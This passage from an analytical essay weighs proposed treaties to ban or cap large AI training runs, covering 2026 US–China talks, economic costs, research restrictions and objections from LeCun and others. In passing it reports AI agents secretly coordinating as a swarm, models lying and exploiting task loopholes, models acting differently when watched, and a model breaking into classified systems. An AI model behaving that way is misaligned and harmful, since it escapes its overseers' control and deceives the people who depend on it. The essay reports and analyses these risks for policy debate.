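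One difference in favour of a ban is that a limit on the size of AI training runs would delay developers more than the 1963 treaty delayed weapons designers, at least at first. The treaty still allowed underground tests, from which designers could learn much of what they needed, so losing the other test environments mattered little to them. An AI developer limited to a much smaller run can't get the same model without better methods or more help from the substitutes just mentioned.

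A weak limit could also use up the political pressure for a strong one. The 1963 treaty committed its parties to keep seeking an end to all tests, but far fewer voters demanded a full ban once the fallout had gone, and the parties took 33 years to agree on a text.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

No major government has proposed to cap training runs. On the first day of Xi's visit to the White House in September, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi urged safeguards that day to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials had held a first US–China dialogue on AI.

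The visit ended with an agreement to continue that dialogue and to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The stated purpose of the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, although readers could easily take the name to mean talks about the systems that MIRI wants to ban.

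Four days later Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It does not limit training or cover any Chinese company.

Bessent gave more detail about the talks with China on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. Such exchanges resemble the early steps in MIRI's plan, since inspectors for any later treaty would need agreed ways to test models. He also said that neither side should have illusions about their differences.

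Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip restrictions. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", a change from his position in September. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ.

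Bessent then said the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military actions without human involvement. VOA did not find this agreement in any written statement from the summit. Even if it were written down, it would restrict how armed forces use AI and would not affect the training of stronger models. VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to cover most of the institutions in the draft treaties.

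China speaks more favorably of international rules, but in vague terms. Its call to keep AI under human control could mean a cap on training, mandatory testing or nothing beyond present law. Beijing has offered neither a numerical limit nor access for inspectors, so there is little indication of what it would sign. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

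The United Nations has made slow progress even on the narrower subject of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. In Geneva on 21 November, countries agreed to spend two more years on a possible accord. According to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), the decision contains no commitment to binding rules, although the secretary-general had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, and said that most countries wanted to work towards a treaty. Those countries could try the General Assembly, as supporters of the nuclear test ban did in 1996, which could produce a text but couldn't make the leading military powers join.

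Support for an outright ban is stronger in the US Congress than in the administration, but is still a minority position. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently forbid superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said it could not wait until 2027.

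Public support for a treaty may depend partly on whether the president campaigns for it. In the summer of 1963, letters to Congress were heavily against the test ban. Kennedy and a citizens' committee campaigned for it, and by September polls showed about 80 per cent of Americans in favour. American unease about AI may be broad enough for a similar campaign, but the sitting president describes AI as a race to be won. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

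## What a ban would cost, and who would bear it

A training limit would have drawbacks even if every government agreed to it and complied. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian governments, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

### Medicine, science and growth

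The size of the loss depends on what stays legal. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep running their existing models, which most businesses have barely begun to use. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* argues that mainstream firms adopt AI slowly and that few can make full use of the newest systems. The columnist's bank, for example, still has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a problem with a transfer. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that a freeze would leave years of gains to be had from existing models.

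Article VII of the draft would require owners to switch the hardware off if the instruments for checking chips were not ready. Hospitals and companies could then lose the models they already use.

Much scientific AI would fit under the limits. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so its developers would not have needed permission. But the largest version of ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP and would have needed one of the draft's exemptions for medical technology.

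The larger loss would be the discoveries that more capable general models might have made. Mint mentions 722 manuscripts released by OpenAI with claimed answers to 377 open questions in mathematics. A company could keep using a model like the one that wrote them if it had finished training the model before the ban, but it could not build a stronger one.

Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* introduces a framework for weighing such gains against a risk of catastrophe, by Chad Jones, an economist on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. It begins with the several hundred dollars people pay for car airbags to make death slightly less likely.

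A much simplified version of the calculation goes like this. Suppose a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in that year, and every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. If advanced AI would make everyone *m* times richer but has a chance *p* of killing everyone, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − p) × (6 + ln m) > 6.

For a tenfold rise in income, the highest acceptable risk, *p*, is 28 per cent. It falls to 13 per cent if extra income loses its value faster, so that 1 − 1/m replaces ln m. Both figures are high, partly because the formula ignores future generations. It also assumes that the only alternative is never to build advanced AI.

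A temporary ban gives up only the benefits that would have come during the delay. About 62 million people die each year. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths from the day a ban began, a ten-year ban would stop AI from saving 310 million people, equal to 3.7 per cent of the current world population. If only lives are counted, the ban would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 3.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of about 0.75 points would be enough.

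So someone who accepts the 10 per cent risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues often cite, and thinks a ban would halve it, should support the ban on either assumption. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should oppose it on the generous assumption and might well oppose it on the other too.

A ban would hurt some people more than others. A patient with a fatal disease has the most to lose from waiting, while a child has more years to benefit from caution. Chipmakers and their investors would lose sales. Some workers would benefit from the extra time because, as Mint notes, redesigning jobs around AI takes longer than replacing the people who do them.

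### Safety research with old models

Some opponents of a pause argue that researchers can make advanced AI safe only by studying it, so a ban would delay the work it was supposed to allow time for. The attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some force, because it involved behaviour that nobody could have observed in models too weak to produce it. Basu recalls in *How to stop the AI apocalypse* that hundreds of agents meant to work independently found ways to communicate and began to act as a swarm.

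American weapons laboratories have faced a similar problem since explosive testing stopped. They run subcritical experiments and computer simulations, and physicists check the simulation programs against records of past tests. The laboratories also take some warheads apart each year to look for corrosion, cracks and other changes, and they X-ray mock primaries as they implode.

The laboratories decide whether a design is still sound by comparing a margin with an uncertainty. Suppose a primary must release 7 units of energy to ignite the second stage, and the simulation predicts 10, give or take 1.5. The margin is 3, twice the uncertainty, so the designers can be fairly confident. If ageing reduced the prediction to 8, the margin would be 1, less than the uncertainty, and they would have to repair or replace something.

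AI researchers under a ban would be better off than these physicists in one respect, because they could run an existing model as often as they liked and examine every weight in it. They would also have plenty left to study. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick the best models into giving forbidden answers, and that models still lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, cites Amodei as saying that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of what happens inside AI models.

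But the laboratories have an easier question, which is whether an old design will still work as it did when tested, and they are wary of changes that take a warhead far from what they tested. Safety researchers want to know how a system that nobody has built would behave. They have no equivalent of the physics in the warhead simulations, so they cannot calculate a margin. An AI model, unlike a warhead, might also behave differently when somebody is watching it.

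One reply is to let AI systems do the safety research, so that a short pause might be enough. OpenAI set up a team for this in 2023 and later disbanded it, and Anthropic is pursuing the same idea. Scher and colleagues doubt it would work. The first systems able to help might be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need a reason to trust advice about reliability from a system that might itself be unreliable.

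The objection is sound for a ban that lasts decades, because researchers would eventually learn most of what they can from old models. The MIRI draft's exemption for safety evaluations would help, but either the United States or China could block it.

### What builds up during a ban

Even a ban that everyone obeys could end dangerously. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, so when the ban ended, a developer could make several model generations' worth of progress in one step. Nobody would have had a chance to notice problems in the skipped generations.

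Suppose that each year the world's AI chips can do *h* times as much training as the year before, and that better methods make each operation *a* times as productive. If the ban ends suddenly after *T* years, the most effective possible training run will have improved by a factor of

J = (h × a)ᵀ.

In the table, *a* is 3 if research continues freely and 1.2 if the treaty slows it. Total chip capacity doubles every year if production is unrestricted and stays level if factories only replace worn-out chips. In the last row, a quarter of the chips that can train models go out of use each year and are not replaced.

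| What happens during the ban | Jump after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods both improve | 36 | 7,800 | 60 million |
| Chip capacity frozen, research free | 9 | 240 | 59,000 |
| Chips improve, research restricted | 5.8 | 80 | 6,300 |
| Chip capacity frozen, research restricted | 1.4 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| Training chips retired, research restricted | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

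These rates are illustrative, and methods would probably improve more slowly if nobody could try them on large runs. But the table shows why limiting chips alone would not be enough. Over five years, freezing chip capacity makes the jump 32 times smaller, while restricting research makes it about 98 times smaller.

The MIRI draft does both, although its limits on chip production would leave room for a modest expansion for approved uses.

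*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint by members of a research group, goes further and proposes what they call a hardwired pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, in some cases with the model's weights built into the circuits. Owners would gradually phase out their older chips. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

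Chips with a model hardwired into them already exist, but few people want hardware tied to a model that will be out of date within months. A pause would remove that drawback, but if someone found a dangerous flaw in the model, the owner would still have to replace the chip to correct the weights.

Governments could also avoid most of the jump by raising the training limit in small steps, but only if they end the ban deliberately. Limits on chips matter most if the treaty collapses, because nobody would then be managing a gradual increase.

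### Forbidden research

Restricting research means controlling what people may study and publish. *Article VIII* of the annotated draft on the book's website covers five kinds of work:

- improvements to the methods behind frontier models that make them more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop or use;
- ways to train models across scattered sites or on consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
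- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

An international office would class each activity as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled activities, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research.

Taken literally, the first category covers a good deal of safety research. Training on human ratings, for example, began partly as a way to make models follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. The newer, narrower text by Scher and colleagues restricts only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify, and it explicitly permits work on particular applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. But officials would still have to decide whether a piece of research counts as a general method or an application.

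Scher and colleagues think the draft's interviews and employment checks could work because few people can do this research. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A small team working on an unfamiliar approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

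PauseAI (2024) also suggests limiting the publication of training algorithms, and compares how this could be done to existing bans on illegal pornography. Limits on algorithms could be harder to apply, because a judge who can recognise a forbidden image may need an expert to tell whether an equation makes training cheaper.

The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if that person was a private citizen with no access to government files. Prosecutions were rare. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

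Nuclear secrecy did slow the spread of nuclear weapons, for reasons that apply only partly to AI. Officials could identify many of the sensitive facts, such as the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, and anyone who learned them still needed a reactor or an enrichment plant. AI researchers share general ideas that have many uses, and they take what they know with them when they change companies. But they still need large numbers of chips to apply those ideas at the frontier.

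Cryptography is a less encouraging precedent. The United States treated encryption as a weapon from 1954 and required a licence to export it. In the 1970s academics published methods that let strangers exchange secret messages. Banks, and later internet companies, needed strong encryption. Activists printed forbidden code in books and on T-shirts. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued after officials told him to register as an arms dealer before publishing his program, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code was protected speech. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls.

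Ideas in AI research seem to spread much as they do in cryptography, and commercial demand for AI is at least as strong. That makes a permanent ban on publishing methods hard to imagine in the United States. Limits on funding and large experiments would be easier to defend in court and might achieve much of the same delay, since most researchers want a salary and a legal job.

### Two governments in charge

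The MIRI draft gives a great deal of power to its initial council of the United States and China. The council alone can amend the treaty for every member. Other countries may recommend changes, but the council need not adopt them. The draft's suggested methods for checking chips include a remote switch that would let the council disable chips in any member country if it could not verify how they were being used.

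A freeze would also preserve the lead of the companies with the best models, most of them American or Chinese. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) says it is natural to suspect that AI executives who ask for a slowdown want to escape a ruinously expensive race or form a cosy cartel with tame regulators. Under a ban they could stop paying for ever larger training runs and face no new competitor with a stronger model. The column still supports slowing down, noting that governments regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power stations despite similar suspicions.

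Countries without leading models would have the strongest grievance. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants them to build one together through Project Tapestry. Each partner would train on its own data and computers and exchange only weights, according to a speech transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). LeCun worries that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI systems made by a handful of American and Chinese companies, at the expense of other languages, cultures and political opinions. *Article VIII* would restrict research on this kind of distributed training, and the ceiling on compute would keep the joint model well behind those already in use.

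Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative concentrates power even more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Basu thinks a few extremely rich people using AI to set up a worldwide police state is a more realistic outcome than machines rebelling. The reply is a good argument against leaving the companies alone, but it doesn't justify a council of two, since the older draft sets the same limits with a broader council and no vetoes.

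The surveillance would fall mainly on businesses and researchers. Owners of more than 16 H100s would have to house them in a declared facility. Before any transfer of AI chips, their government would have to give the treaty's technical body at least 14 days' notice and get its approval. Nobody could destroy even a broken chip without supervision. Scher and colleagues compare these rules with existing American practice, under which government inspectors work permanently at every commercial nuclear power plant and no slaughterhouse may operate without an inspector on site. Hardly anyone owns 16 such chips at home, so at first the rules would have little effect on private life.

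A long ban could come to intrude on ordinary people, because better training methods would eventually make home computers a concern for inspectors. Governments have held back other technologies for decades without a police state. No American utility started building a new nuclear reactor between 1978 and 2013, for example, largely because regulation and cost had made reactors uneconomic. But nobody can build a reactor at home. Stricter controls on research would delay the point at which inspectors had to worry about home computers, so a treaty that left scientists alone would probably have to intrude more on everyone else.

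### Whether it is too soon

In the same speech, given at a United Nations meeting in June 2026, LeCun also disputed the fears behind such treaties, calling the dangers of AI "very widely overstated" and saying that human-level intelligence would take much longer than two or three years. He was arguing against limiting access to AI, which he compared to restricting the printing press in the 15th century and called "medieval obscurantism".

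LeCun was blunter at the VivaTech fair in Paris that month. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports him saying that large language models are useful, but that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes his summary of what governments should do: "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." He has founded a company to develop a different kind of AI, so he has an interest in this argument, just as the heads of the language-model companies have an interest in theirs.

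His technical case is that language models only store and repeat knowledge, except in programming and mathematics. In those fields a computer can check the answers, so the models can improve by practice and invent new things "a little bit". OpenAI has since released its 722 manuscripts, and if the proofs hold up, "a little bit" looks too cautious. More importantly, AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, so models that excelled only at those could still speed up the search for a successor to language models.

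Some of the danger is already here. Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency as confirming that Mythos, an Anthropic model, broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. That is a reason to act against cyberattacks, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is close.

Evidence about loss of control is weaker. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt, 2026) cites warnings from Britain's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report, but both describe the worst case, not its likelihood. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are informed guesses about something that has never happened, so they cannot prove LeCun wrong, though they show that his confidence is not the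 consensus.

If he is right, a ban on large language models would prevent no catastrophe, but the world would also lose less from it, because systems that cannot approach human intelligence are unlikely to cure most diseases. The restrictions on research would then do more harm, since they could hold back the alternative approaches he expects to succeed.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Miotti expects algorithms and chips to improve until the resources needed to build superintelligence are too small to monitor, possibly within a few years. If so, governments that waited for proof might get it only after a treaty had become impossible to enforce. This risk is a strong reason to start registering chips and testing inspection methods now, since doing so would do little harm if LeCun turned out to be right, but a weaker reason to impose a ceiling as low as 10²⁴ FLOP immediately.
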